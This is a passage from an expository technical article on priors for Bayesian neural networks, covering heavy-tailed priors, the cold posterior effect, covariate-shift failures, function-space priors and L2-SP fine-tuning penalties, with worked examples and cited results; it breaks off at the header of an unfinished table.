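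A more serious doubt is whether a prior should copy trained weights at all. *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights* (2024) notes that weights initialized as Gaussian tend to become steadily more heavy-tailed during gradient descent. The tails may therefore partly reflect the training method. In *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik (2026) ask whether a prior should reinforce such tails or counteract them, and think the answer depends on the desired bias.

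### Heavy tails and sparse networks

Heavy-tailed priors can also shrink most weights strongly while still allowing a few large ones. For a weight ten standard deviations from zero, a Gaussian prior adds a penalty of 50 to the MAP objective, while a Laplace prior with the same variance adds about 14.

Many of these priors are scale mixtures. One draws a variance at random for each weight, then draws the weight from a Gaussian with that variance. If the variance follows an inverse-gamma distribution, the result is a Student-t. The horseshoe prior, a popular choice for sparse models, is

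w ~ N(0, τ²λ²)

τ is a scale shared by all the weights, and λ is a separate scale for each. Both follow a half-Cauchy distribution, which allows values close to zero as well as very large ones. In the one-weight example, with τ fixed at 1, the posterior mean is the value given by the data multiplied by λ²/(1 + λ²). A λ of 0.1 keeps 1% of that value, and a λ of 10 keeps 99%. Under the half-Cauchy, this fraction has its highest density near 0 and near 1, so the prior tends either to shrink a weight almost to zero or to leave it nearly unchanged. A small τ shrinks most weights almost to zero.

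Arnstad and colleagues use a prior in which the weights entering a hidden unit share a total variance. Random proportions that add up to one divide it among the weights, so a larger share for one input leaves less for the rest. On simulated and real data, the resulting networks used substantially fewer effective parameters than networks with standard sparse priors and held up better when small weights were deleted (pruning). These advantages were clearest on moderately small datasets with correlated inputs. Predictions were competitive, so the benefit is mainly a more compact network.

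Heavy-tailed priors make optimisation harder because their gradients vanish for large weights, as *Edge-preserving Bayesian neural networks via hierarchical sparsity-promoting priors* (2026) explains. To avoid this, the paper treats the variances as further unknowns, so that each weight is Gaussian given its variance. *Shrinkage prior for implicit generative models* (2026) cites the hypothesis that the default Gaussian prior is bad as a reason to use the horseshoe prior in networks that generate data. It argues that Gaussian shrinkage may be too weak for large models, which is particularly dangerous when data are scarce.

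### How much of the effect is due to the prior

The long HMC runs of Izmailov and colleagues contradicted the case against the Gaussian prior. They trained a residual network on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images without the usual data augmentation (randomly flipped and shifted copies of the images). At T = 1, with a prior variance of 0.2, the Bayesian average classified 89.6% of test images correctly, compared with 83.4% for a single SGD network and 88.5% for a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of 50 separately trained networks. On the film reviews, T = 1 gave better accuracy and likelihood than any other temperature they tried.

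The choice of prior mattered little in these runs. Variances that were too small hurt performance, but a wide range worked well, and every variance Izmailov and colleagues tested beat SGD. On the film reviews, accuracy was 86.6% with a Gaussian prior, 86.3% with a mixture of two Gaussians and 86.9% with the heavier-tailed logistic distribution. The researchers suggest that under a wide prior nearly every sampled network is very confident, so widening the prior further changes little. Averaging the networks' predictions can still give sensible probabilities, because those predictions differ. They conclude that the architecture matters far more than the details of the prior.

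All the priors in the experiment were centred at zero, treated the weights as independent, and contained no information about the task. Their similar performance therefore does not show that a more informative prior would also make no difference.

Izmailov and colleagues attribute the cold posterior effect largely to data augmentation. The effect disappeared when they reran Wenzel and colleagues' code without augmentation. Flipped and shifted copies carry some extra information, but the usual likelihood counts each image only once, so the posterior may be wider than the evidence warrants. A lower temperature compensates by narrowing the posterior. Fortuin and colleagues also found that the effect almost vanished in their residual network without augmentation.

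Data augmentation does not fully explain the cold posterior effect. Wenzel and colleagues did not augment the film reviews and still found the effect there. The two studies of that task used different samplers and very different prior variances, 1 in the first and 1/40 in the second. Giving up augmentation also reduces accuracy. Wenzel and colleagues' SGD network reached 92.2% on CIFAR-10 with augmentation, more than the Bayesian average achieved without it, although the networks and the numbers of training images differed. According to Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Nabarro and colleagues found that the effect can persist even when augmentation is handled in a properly Bayesian way.

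Another explanation, from Laurence Aitchison, is that the likelihood misrepresents how noisy the labels are. Suppose that three people label each image and the dataset keeps only the images on which they agree. If the network gives "frog" a probability of 0.8, the probability that all three choose "frog" is 0.8³, or about 0.51. The correct likelihood for an agreed label is therefore the ordinary one cubed, as if each image appeared three times. Using the ordinary likelihood undercounts the evidence, and cooling partly corrects for this. According to *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022), this kind of curation can account for only part of the effect.

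These explanations can all be right in different cases. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the cold posterior effect with curation alone, with data augmentation alone and with the prior alone. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues more generally that the effect implies underfitting, which could come from too wide a spread of weights, too strong a prior or too diffuse a likelihood.

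Work from 2025 and 2026 extends the question beyond sampling and image classification. *Priors Matter* (van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan, 2025) studied networks that learn to play simple video games by estimating the future reward of each action. Lower temperatures improved the scores without any augmentation, even in the game used to tune the settings at T = 1. The trained weights again had heavier tails than a Gaussian, and switching to a Laplace prior improved performance with almost no extra computation. A prior fitted to the weights of networks trained on other tasks did better still. The prediction errors followed neither a Gaussian nor a logistic distribution, so the Gaussian likelihood was also wrong, and the prior may be only part of the problem.

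Cheng and colleagues compared Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors on three image datasets without data augmentation, using approximations that are computationally feasible in practice and temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. Within each method, the curves for the four priors largely overlapped. The choice of approximation mattered much more. Variational inference with an independent Gaussian for each weight showed a pronounced cold posterior effect, while the results for the Laplace approximation varied. Cheng and colleagues advise choosing the inference method and tuning the temperature on validation data before working on the prior family.

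Their networks were convolutional, and Fortuin and colleagues had also found little difference between heavy-tailed and Gaussian priors at T = 1 in convolutional networks. These results therefore don't contradict the gain in fully connected networks, but that gain does not reliably predict how image models in current use will behave. In those models, the cold posterior effect does not reliably measure how bad the prior is.

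### Directions that the training data never constrain

The comparisons so far mostly used test data that resembled the training data. The prior matters much more when the inputs change, which is called covariate shift. Izmailov and colleagues also tested their networks on CIFAR-10-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich made by adding noise, blur and other distortions to the CIFAR-10 test images.

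| Method | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| HMC average | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Single SGD network | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Stochastic-gradient sampling | 89.3% | 78.8% |

The most faithful approximation to the posterior lost its advantage over a single network. On the most heavily pixelated images, it scored 44%, while the single network, a MAP estimate, scored 69%. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) traced the failure to weights that the training data contain no information about.

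In MNIST, the pixels near the corners are black, with value zero, in every training image. The first layer multiplies each of these dead pixels by a weight, and the product is zero whatever the weight. Write u for such a weight and v for all the others. The likelihood depends on v alone, so if the prior treats u and v as independent,

p(u, v | D) ∝ p(D | v) p(v) p(u)

The posterior for u equals its prior, no matter how many digits the network is trained on. The MAP estimate sets u to zero, where the prior density is highest. A sample from the posterior gives u a random value, which can harm predictions only when a test image has something in the corner.

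Suppose that 100 pixels are dead and a smudge on a test image raises each to 0.5. With N(0, 1) priors, these pixels add a random amount to the input of a hidden ReLU unit, with variance 100 × 0.25 = 25 and standard deviation 5. If the rest of the digit contributes 1.0, the unit correctly outputs 1.0 in the MAP network. Over the posterior samples, its output averages about 2.5 and exceeds 6 in one sample out of six. A unit that should stay off, with an input of −1.0 from the rest of the digit, outputs about 1.5 on average. Averaging would cancel these errors in a linear model, but not here, because the ReLU sets negative inputs to zero.

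Dead pixels are easy to remove, but the same problem arises whenever the training inputs satisfy a fixed linear relation. If all the training photographs have the same average brightness, adding a constant to every weight entering a unit and adjusting its bias to compensate changes no training prediction. The weights therefore keep their prior in that direction, which makes predictions for a brighter photograph vary randomly. For a convolutional layer, the relation has to hold within the small patches that the filter covers. Izmailov and colleagues confirmed this on MNIST. The sampled first-layer weights matched the prior almost exactly along directions in which the images hardly vary. Noise along the 50 directions of least variation damaged the Bayesian average but barely affected the MAP estimate. The two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation.

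A heavy-tailed prior does not fix the problem, because weights that the data don't constrain keep that prior in the posterior. On digits with altered brightness or added fog, a convolutional network with a Laplace prior did no better than guessing, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. Cooling the posterior helped with some kinds of noise but made little difference on average. The ensemble avoids the failure because each member is close to a MAP estimate, and several posterior approximations that need little compute avoid it for similar reasons. A less accurate approximation can therefore make a poor prior look better than it is.

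Izmailov and colleagues' remedy is to change the prior covariance of the first layer to αΣ + εI, where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs, α sets the scale and ε is a small constant. The weights then have almost no prior variance in directions where the inputs do not vary. Σ depends on the images but not their labels, so the labels are not counted twice. This prior improved robustness in most of their tests and made the Bayesian average competitive with deep ensembles, but the average still did worse than the MAP estimate on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast.

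Small datasets leave more directions in weight space unconstrained. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and 200 such photographs can constrain at most 200 directions in the weights entering each unit of a fully connected first layer. Convolution helps a great deal because a 3 × 3 filter on a colour image has only 27 weights and each photograph supplies thousands of patches. The problem can return in later layers, where the data do not constrain the weights leaving a unit that outputs zero for every training image. Izmailov and colleagues found that Bayesian averages can do worse than MAP estimates when training data are scarce, even without a deliberate change in the inputs. The standard prior supplies random weights in the unconstrained directions, whereas a narrow prior centred on pretrained weights would supply values learned from other images.

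## Stating the prior through predictions

The dermatologist cannot give a plausible range for any weight, but she can say how the network's predictions should behave. They should not depend on the skin around the lesion, and a photograph of something other than skin should get roughly even odds. A function-space prior expresses beliefs like these about the network's outputs, and an algorithm then finds weights consistent with them.

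David Wolpert argued in 1993 that the real aim of MAP estimation is to find the most probable function, and that the weights are only a means to it. He also derived the exact conversion between a density over weights and a density over functions, as Rudner, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) recount in *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks*. Where changing the weights barely changes the outputs, many weight vectors give nearly the same function, and the function's density must include them all. The conversion requires the determinant of a matrix with a row and a column for every weight, which nobody can compute for a large network, so later methods try to avoid it.

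### Matching a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process is a convenient target because its kernel directly sets how smooth the functions are, over what distances they vary and whether they repeat. Flam-Shepherd, Requeima and Duvenaud proposed fitting a weight prior to such a target in 2017, and Tran and colleagues later did the same. The modeller starts with a weight prior that has adjustable settings, such as a variance for each layer, and picks a set of inputs. She draws many networks from the prior and functions from the Gaussian process, and records the values of both at those inputs. An optimiser then adjusts the settings until the two sets of values have similar distributions.

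Rescaling the weights is enough to match the target's variance, but matching the correlations between outputs at different inputs is harder. With one hidden ReLU layer, independent zero-centred Gaussian weights and no biases, the outputs at any two inputs at right angles have a correlation of 0.32, whatever the variances. If the target kernel makes those outputs independent, no choice of variances will fit it, so the prior needs a richer form.

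Alberts and Bilionis (2026), in *Bayesian neural networks with interpretable priors from Mercer kernels*, object that methods of this type tie the user to a particular inference algorithm and usually need some of the training data in advance. They write down a density over the weights instead. By Mercer's theorem, a suitable kernel is a sum of fixed patterns φₙ, each with a variance λₙ:

k(s, t) = Σ λₙ φₙ(s) φₙ(t)

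If cₙ(w) is the amount of pattern n in the function that a network with weights w computes, their prior is

p(w) ∝ exp(−½ Σ cₙ(w)² / λₙ)

For Brownian motion between 0 and 1, the first pattern is a quarter of a sine wave with variance 0.41, and the tenth oscillates rapidly and has variance 0.0011. A coefficient of 0.5 adds 0.31 to the MAP penalty for the first pattern and about 111 for the tenth. The prior therefore penalizes fast variation much more than slow variation, without referring to individual weights.

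The computation needed to evaluate this prior grows in proportion to the number of weights. An earlier method with the same aim, the ridgelet prior, requires matrix inversions, for which the computation grows with the cube of the layer width. The Mercer formula contains integrals over the input space, but stochastic-gradient sampling needs only unbiased gradient estimates, which a few random inputs can supply.

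The formula omits Wolpert's conversion factor, so functions that many weight vectors can produce get more probability than the Gaussian process would give them. However, Alberts and Bilionis report numerical evidence that as networks sampled from the prior get wider, they approach true Brownian motion. They apply the prior to regression with uneven noise, periodic time series and a physical inverse problem. In such problems an engineer can often say how smooth the answer should be, but it is much less clear what kernel a dermatologist should choose for photographs.

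### Comparing with a simpler model

A modeller who cannot fully describe the right function may still know that it should not be much more complicated than necessary. Nalisnick and colleagues express this preference in their predictive complexity prior. They choose a simple reference model and compare the full model's predictions with it using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. They then put a prior on the divergence and convert it exactly into a prior on a weight variance.

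A linear model shows the conversion. Let y = xβ plus noise of variance 1, with β ~ N(0, s²), and let the reference model set β to zero. The average divergence between the two models' predictions is

κ = x²s² / 2

If π is the modeller's prior on κ, the change-of-variables rule gives the prior on the variance:

p(s²) = π(x²s²/2) · x²/2

A divergence of 1 corresponds to a variance of 2 when x = 1 and 32 when x = 0.25. Small inputs need large coefficients to change the predictions, and the prior accounts for this automatically. The default choice of π has very heavy tails, so strong evidence can override the preference for the simple model.

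For a deep network, the reference model for each layer is the same network without that layer. In a residual network with Gaussian noise, the divergence is proportional to the variance that the extra layer adds to the predictions. The prior can then shrink a layer that contributes little until the network is effectively shallower. The conversion works only if each divergence corresponds to exactly one weight variance, which Nalisnick and colleagues prove for ordinary ReLU networks.

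The gains in the experiments were modest. On seven small regression datasets, the predictive complexity prior had lower error than both a fixed variance and a conventional shrinkage prior on three, and tied on a fourth. The experiments also covered few-shot learning, where a network must learn to separate five classes from one or five examples of each. In these tasks, each task's weights have a Gaussian prior centred on weights shared by all the tasks, and the reference model uses the shared weights unchanged. With one example per class on mini-ImageNet, accuracy was 47.7% with a flat prior on the variance, 48.5% with a shrinkage prior and 49.3% with the predictive complexity prior. The difference between the shrinkage and predictive complexity priors is smaller than the reported uncertainty of 1.8 points, although the order was the same in all four few-shot comparisons.

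This prior controls one number per layer, so it can limit how much a layer does but cannot express a belief about which inputs should matter.

### Turning a rule into a weight prior

*Bayesian Neural Networks with Domain Knowledge Priors* (Sam, Pukdee and colleagues, 2024) presents priors that can express such beliefs. The modeller writes a loss φ(w, x) that is zero when a network with weights w obeys a rule at input x and positive when it does not. If a classifier should ignore the background of an image, for instance, φ measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the background pixels. A dermatologist could use this loss to make a classifier ignore the skin around a lesion, given a program that outlines the lesion.

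Their method, called Banana, treats each unlabelled input as an observation that the violation is zero, give or take a tolerance t. Bayes' rule then turns a standard Gaussian prior p(w) into

p(w | rule) ∝ p(w) · exp(−Σ φ(w, x)² / 2t²)

with the sum over the unlabelled inputs. Variational inference approximates this distribution by a Gaussian with a learned mean and a low-rank covariance, which describes how the weights vary together along a few learned directions. That Gaussian is the prior for the labelled data. One could instead add φ to the training loss, but then every network in an ensemble would need its own training run with the rule. Here the rule enters once, and any number of posterior samples can use the result.

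Sam and colleagues tested the method with small two-layer networks. In the first task in the table, the training digits have a background patch that reveals the label, but the patch is misleading at test time. The medical rule lists blood and urine results that call for treating low blood pressure. Under the pendulum rule, a swinging pendulum with friction cannot gain energy.

| Task and measure | Standard Gaussian prior | Rule-based prior |
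|---|---|---|
| Digits, accuracy (higher is better) | 76.4% | 78.2% |
| Digits, rule violation | 1.06 | 0.44 |
| Intensive care, AUROC (higher is better) | 0.6981 | 0.6983 |
| Intensive care, rule violation | 0.1624 | 0.1619 |
| Pendulum, prediction error (lower is better) | 0.0036 | 0.0041 |
| Pendulum, rule violation | 0.032 | 0.0025 |

AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The rule improved predictions only for the digits, where the labelled data were misleading. In intensive care, the labels already implied most of the rule, and in the pendulum task, the 18,000 labelled examples were enough without it.

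A weight prior learned for one network cannot be used directly in a network with more units. Sam and colleagues therefore fit a new prior for the larger network, so that networks drawn from the two priors give similar predictions on unlabelled inputs. This step does not need the rule used to learn the first prior, so it is possible even if, for example, a hospital cannot share the patient data behind the rule. In a wider two-layer network, the average rule violation on the digits was 0.0015 under the transferred prior, compared with 0.50 under the standard Gaussian.

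That figure is limited evidence that the prior helps, because a network can obey the rule without being useful. A classifier that gives every image the same output ignores the background, and suitable constant outputs also satisfy the medical and pendulum rules. The transfer test measured only rule violation in networks drawn from the prior, not how well they learned afterwards, and it did not include a deeper or convolutional network.

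### Penalising predictions directly

Another group of methods leaves the weight prior aside and puts the function-space prior into the training objective. Sun and colleagues proposed in 2019 to choose a distribution q over functions that maximises

expected log-likelihood − KL(q(f) ‖ p(f))

where p(f) is usually a Gaussian process. Burt and colleagues showed a year later that this objective is not well defined when q comes from a neural network. A network with a million weights can produce only a million-dimensional family of functions, and a Gaussian process typically gives that family probability zero, so the divergence is infinite. An algorithm that compares the functions at a limited number of inputs can still get a finite answer, but the answer depends on the inputs. Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, make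 the calculation feasible for large networks by replacing the network with an approximation that is linear in its weights.

Function-space empirical Bayes (FS-EB), which Rudner and colleagues propose in *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks*, goes back to a prior over weights and uses a pretrained network to build it. The modeller picks a batch of context inputs and pretends to have observed an output of zero for every class at each of them. Zero outputs mean equal probabilities, so this invented observation expresses the belief that the network should be unsure there. Updating a standard Gaussian on it gives the prior for the target task, and the quantity to minimise becomes

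training loss + (a/2) Σ zᵀK⁻¹z + (b/2)‖w‖²

Here z lists the network's outputs for one class at the context inputs, the sum runs over the classes, and a and b set the strength of the two penalties. The matrix K is HHᵀ + I, where each row of H holds the pretrained network's features for one context input.

With two context images whose pretrained features are identical and have squared length 4, K has 5 on the diagonal and 4 elsewhere. The value of zᵀK⁻¹z is then 0.89 for outputs of 2 and 2, and 8 for outputs of 2 and −2. If the features are instead at right angles, with the same length, both pairs give 1.6. The penalty therefore discourages confident outputs in general, but it is most severe when outputs differ between images with similar pretrained features, which is how knowledge from the source task enters the prior.

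Rudner and colleagues fine-tuned an 18-layer residual network, pretrained on ImageNet, on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over five runs. Calibration error is the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. The last row gives the chance that an image from outside CIFAR-10 gets a more uncertain prediction than an image from CIFAR-10.

| Measure | Standard fine-tuning | FS-EB |
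|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| NLL | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Calibration error | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| Detection of outside images | 96.3% | 98.9% |

The prior improved the probabilities without changing the accuracy. Rudner and colleagues also report better uncertainty estimates, and often better accuracy, from fine-tuning a larger network to detect melanoma, eye disease and leaf disease. They allow practically no spread around the trained weights, so these are results for single networks, and the gain comes from the changed objective rather than from Bayesian averaging.

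Rudner, Pan and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to text as well as images in *Fine-Tuning with Uncertainty-Aware Priors Makes Vision and Language Foundation Models More Reliable*. Their prior favours weights that give uncertain predictions on inputs meaningfully different from the training data. It significantly improved calibration, detection of unfamiliar inputs, and selective prediction, in which the model gives no prediction for the inputs where it is least certain.

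A prior over predictions can also be centred on the pretrained model's predictions. *Bayesian Principles Improve Prompt Learning In Vision-Language Models* does this for models that link images with text, when fine-tuning changes only a small set of added parameters. The pretrained model supplies the mean of the prior over class scores, which discourages overfitting to a few examples. This makes sense if the pretrained model is already competent at the task, a condition that FS-EB's pull towards even odds does not require.

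### Which inputs to use

A hundred evenly spaced points cover the range of one input variable, but no set of points covers the space of colour photographs, so the modeller has to choose the inputs where her belief about predictions should apply. For this context, Rudner and colleagues suggest distorted copies of the training images or a related dataset. When they used handwritten Japanese characters as context for a classifier of clothing images, detection of handwritten digits as outside images rose from 94.9% to 99.9%. The CIFAR-10 experiment is more convincing because the context, other photographs of objects, was less similar to the outside images, which were house numbers. Detection still rose from 93.0% to 99.4%.

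In *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data*, Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout (2026) measured how much the choice matters for predicting deaths in hospital from 48 hours of intensive-care records and a chest X-ray. They approximated the posterior by variational inference, and their objective was the usual one minus a penalty for confident predictions at context inputs. Some of these inputs were corrupted copies of the training data, with noisy or time-reversed records and blurred, flipped or inverted X-rays. Others came from real patients whose records and X-rays matched unusually poorly, according to a separate network trained without labels. Selective AUROC in the table is the AUROC on the remaining patients, averaged as the model sets aside increasing numbers of its least certain cases.

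| Context inputs | AUROC | Selective AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard Gaussian prior) | 0.820 | 0.711 |
| Poorly matched patients | 0.821 | 0.749 |
| Corrupted copies | 0.832 | 0.841 |
| Both | 0.835 | 0.857 |

The corrupted copies produced most of the gain. The poorly matched patients also belong to the training set, so the objective trains the network both to fit their outcomes and to be unsure about them. This may be why they helped less. With X-rays alone and corrupted copies as context, the method did not beat an ordinary network on selective AUROC (0.567 against 0.569).

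Flipping and cropping are standard in data augmentation, where they express the belief that the answer stays the same, but here they mark an input as one on which the network should be unsure. A dermatologist who thinks that turning the camera does not change the diagnosis should not use rotated lesions as context. Stating a prior through predictions is easier than stating it weight by weight, but the modeller can still state one that contradicts her beliefs.

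### Whether the target should be a Gaussian process

A network whose prior matched a Gaussian process at every input would also have that process's posterior. Its features could not adapt to the data, the limitation that Aitchison and others see in infinitely wide networks. The rule experiments included a prior fitted by Tran and colleagues' method to a kernel that compares inputs by distance. On the digits with misleading patches, this prior was no more accurate than the standard Gaussian (75.5% against 76.4%, with an uncertainty of 0.7 points), and its rule violation was higher (1.54 against 1.06). The kernel cannot treat the patch differently from the digit.

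Alberts and Bilionis designed their method to have a fixed kernel with a clear meaning. Exact Gaussian process regression takes time that grows with the cube of the number of data points, so they want a network that makes similar predictions on larger datasets. Losing the ability to learn features may matter little when an engineer knows how smooth or periodic a physical quantity is, but this argument is much weaker for photographs.

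The target can also be non-Gaussian. In *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs*, Wang-Henderson, Kaufman and colleagues (2025) transform functions drawn from a Gaussian process so that their values are bounded and skewed, as measurements of drug binding strength often are. They train a network to reproduce these functions, freeze it and add it to a second network that learns from real data. On synthetic data, this prior hardly changed the scores for individual predictions but improved joint predictions for several inputs. Joint predictions matter in drug discovery because chemists test molecules in batches and do not want every molecule in a batch to fail for the same reason.

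In a simulated search through 46,000 molecules, the method needed a fifth as many rounds as a greedy search to find an equally potent molecule. Most of the molecules were synthetic, though, and their labels came from the same kind of bent Gaussian process, which favoured the prior. A search through the company's own library needed up to ten times fewer rounds. Wang-Henderson and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which Gaussian process priors over functions were more robust than weight priors in similar searches.

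For images, it is most useful to compute the kernel from learned features instead of pixels, as FS-EB does. The kernel may then change little when a lesion moves to another corner of the frame. How well this works depends on how well the features suit the target task. FS-EB uses the pretrained weights only as a starting point for training and to compute K, and its penalty on the weights still pulls them towards zero.

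## Centring the prior on pretrained weights

The simplest pretrained prior moves the centre of the Gaussian from zero to the pretrained weights and keeps the same variance in every direction.

### The L2-SP penalty

Let w₀ be the pretrained backbone weights, w the backbone weights during fine-tuning and V the weights of the new head. In the notation of Harvey and colleagues, m is now w₀ and S is still the identity:

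w ~ N(w₀, λI) and V ~ N(0, τI)

The MAP estimate then minimises

training loss + ‖w − w₀‖² / 2λ + ‖V‖² / 2τ

The new head has its own zero-centred penalty. When the loss is averaged over n examples, the penalties become (α/2)‖w − w₀‖² and (β/2)‖V‖², with α = 1/(nλ) and β = 1/(nτ). The same α therefore gives a narrower prior on a larger dataset. With α = 0.01, the prior standard deviation of a backbone weight is 0.71 for 200 photographs and 0.09 for 12,000.

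At each step of size η, L2-SP moves a backbone weight a fraction ηα of the way back to its pretrained value. Weight decay moves it the same fraction of the way to zero. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, who named the penalty (SP stands for "starting point"), worked out where the two forces balance. Suppose that the loss alone has its minimum at w*. Along a direction in which the loss has curvature h, the penalised minimum is at

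(h w* + α w₀) / (h + α)

With α = 0.01 and a curvature of 1, the result is 99% w* and 1% w₀. With a curvature of 0.0001, it is 1% w* and 99% w₀. Weight decay follows the same formula with zero in place of w₀, so the two penalties differ most in directions that the target data hardly constrain, where L2-SP keeps the values from the source task and weight decay replaces them with zeros.

### From capital letters to photographs

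The idea predates its use in deep networks. Chelba and Acero (2006), in *Adaptation of maximum entropy capitalizer*, used it to restore capital letters to text without them, such as the output of a speech recogniser. They first trained a model on 20 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, then adapted it to transcripts of broadcast news. The prior's mean was the newspaper model's weights, with zeros for features that appeared only in the transcripts. They chose the variance that gave the best accuracy on held-out text.

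Adapting the model to 25,000 words of ABC transcripts cut the error rate on other ABC text from 1.8% to 1.4%. Adapting it to 73,000 words from CNN and NPR cut the error rate on their text from 2.2% to 1.4%. Adding new features made almost no difference, so the gain came from adjusting the model's existing weights. But an adapted model can be worse outside its new domain. Adapting to CNN and NPR raised the error rate on ABC text from 1.8% to 2.4%.

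Chelba and Acero's model has two properties that deep networks lack. It has no hidden layers, so each weight measures how strongly one feature, such as a word or a suffix, favours one kind of capitalisation, and keeps that meaning in the new domain. Its training objective also has a single minimum, so the fully trained model does not depend on the initial weights, and the old weights can help only through the prior.

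Li, Grandvalet and Davoine tested the penalty on a 101-layer residual network. They pretrained it on either ImageNet or Places 365, a large collection of scene photographs, and fine-tuned it on three smaller collections: indoor scenes in 67 classes, dogs of 120 breeds, and everyday objects (Caltech 256). They chose α and β by cross-validation, then trained each final configuration five times. The table gives the average test accuracy after pretraining on the more similar source, which was Places 365 for the indoor scenes and ImageNet for the other two.

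| Target task | Training images per class | Weight decay | L2-SP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 80 | 79.6% | 84.2% |
| Dog breeds | 100 | 81.4% | 85.1% |
| Caltech 256 | 30 | 81.5% | 83.5% |
| Caltech 256 | 60 | 85.3% | 86.4% |

The standard deviations were between 0.1 and 0.5 points, too small for chance in training to explain the gains. However, all five runs used the same images and pretrained weights, so the spread does not show how much results would vary with another sample of photographs. On Caltech 256, halving the training data nearly doubled the gain, as one would expect of an informative prior. L2-SP also beat weight decay when the researchers swapped the two sources, though accuracy was lower overall.

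Freezing the early layers is a cruder way to keep pretrained weights. It improved ordinary fine-tuning considerably, but even with the best number of frozen layers it did not match L2-SP, which adds less than 1% to the computation. Penalties on the absolute distance from w₀ can hold individual weights exactly at their pretrained values, but they did worse, apparently because SGD handles their abrupt gradients badly. Weighting each squared distance by the Fisher information did not further improve results on the target tasks.

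The L2-SP penalty clearly helped preserve performance on the source task. After fine-tuning on indoor scenes, and with the original head restored, the network trained with weight decay lost 24.1 points of accuracy on Places 365, while the one trained with L2-SP lost 5.3. However, only accuracy on the target task is evidence of whether the prior improves generalisation, because a network can retain old knowledge without learning a new task better.

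### Starting point and prior

Both methods in the table start from the pretrained weights, so the comparison measures what the prior adds to a good starting point, not how much the starting point contributes by itself.

A model with two weights shows how the starting point affects the result of training. Suppose the model predicts w₁ + w₂ and the target data consist of one example with the value 2. Every pair of weights that sums to 2 fits perfectly, so all these pairs have the same loss. Gradient descent changes both weights by equal amounts, so it goes from pretrained weights of (3, 1) to (2, 0), and from (0, 0) to (1, 1). In each case it reaches the perfect fit nearest to its starting point. A very weak L2-SP penalty centred on that point would lead to the same fit.

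With weight decay, however small the coefficient, the minimum of the objective is close to (1, 1) wherever training starts. But training may stop long before it gets there, which can preserve the inherited difference between the two weights. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine used a 9,000-step schedule with an initial learning rate of 0.01 and momentum, which adds part of each step to the next and in this example makes the steps about ten times as effective. With these settings, a decay coefficient of 0.0001 would shrink the inherited difference by only 6%, while a coefficient of 0.01 would almost eliminate it.

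Li, Grandvalet and Davoine report that Grachten and Chacón ran the opposite experiment, keeping the L2-SP penalty but starting from random weights, and found that the networks behaved much like ones trained from scratch. The reason may be that a random start probably leads towards a different ordering of the hidden units, for which the pretrained weights are a poor centre.

The influence of the starting point can also fade during fine-tuning. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on an artificial grammar in which each symbol had six interchangeable expansions. They then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only three of the six. The network soon stopped producing the other three, but its internal representations still encoded the expansions as equivalent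 for orders of magnitude more steps. Eventually the random part of the gradient updates moved the weights far enough from their pretrained values to destroy this knowledge.

Luo and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with each kind of penalty. Strong weight decay made the network lose its old representations sooner, while a pull towards the pretrained weights delayed this or, when strong enough, prevented it throughout the run. Neither penalty changed how quickly the network adopted the new behaviour. Luo and colleagues measured what the network retained over runs of up to ten million steps, not how well it generalised from a few examples. Their results still show that a prior can keep acting after the effect of the initialisation has worn off.

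### When an initialisation acts as a penalty

The penalty implicit in a starting point has an exact formula for one simple family of networks. In *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) studied linear regression in which the coefficient of each input is a product of two weights, βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. The predictions are linear in the inputs, but the training dynamics are nonlinear because the gradients for u and v each depend on the other weight.

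Suppose that training uses squared error, infinitely small steps and no weight decay, and that it converges to coefficients that fit the data exactly. Let β⁰ be the pretrained coefficients, and let uᵢ² − vᵢ² = 2μ at the start for every input. Training preserves this imbalance between the layers. Among all the coefficient vectors that fit the data, it selects the one with the smallest

D(β, β⁰) = φ(β) − φ(β⁰) − ∇φ(β⁰)·(β − β⁰)

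where

φ(β) = ½ Σ [βᵢ arcsinh(βᵢ/μ) − √(βᵢ² + μ²)]

D measures how far φ at β lies above the tangent to φ at β⁰. It is zero when β = β⁰ and positive otherwise, so under these conditions starting from the pretrained coefficients has the same effect as adding an explicit penalty centred on them.

The penalty's form depends on μ. If μ is much larger than the coefficients, φ is nearly quadratic and D is approximately ‖β − β⁰‖²/4μ, the squared distance that L2-SP would use if applied to the coefficients. When μ approaches zero, so that the two layers are balanced, D divided by ½ log(1/μ) approaches a different penalty:

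- a coefficient that was zero after pretraining costs its absolute value;
- a coefficient that keeps its pretrained sign costs nothing, whatever its size;
- a coefficient that reverses its sign costs twice its absolute value.

The table compares the two penalties for pretrained coefficients of (3, −2, 0).

| New coefficients | Squared distance | Penalty with balanced layers |
|---|---|---|
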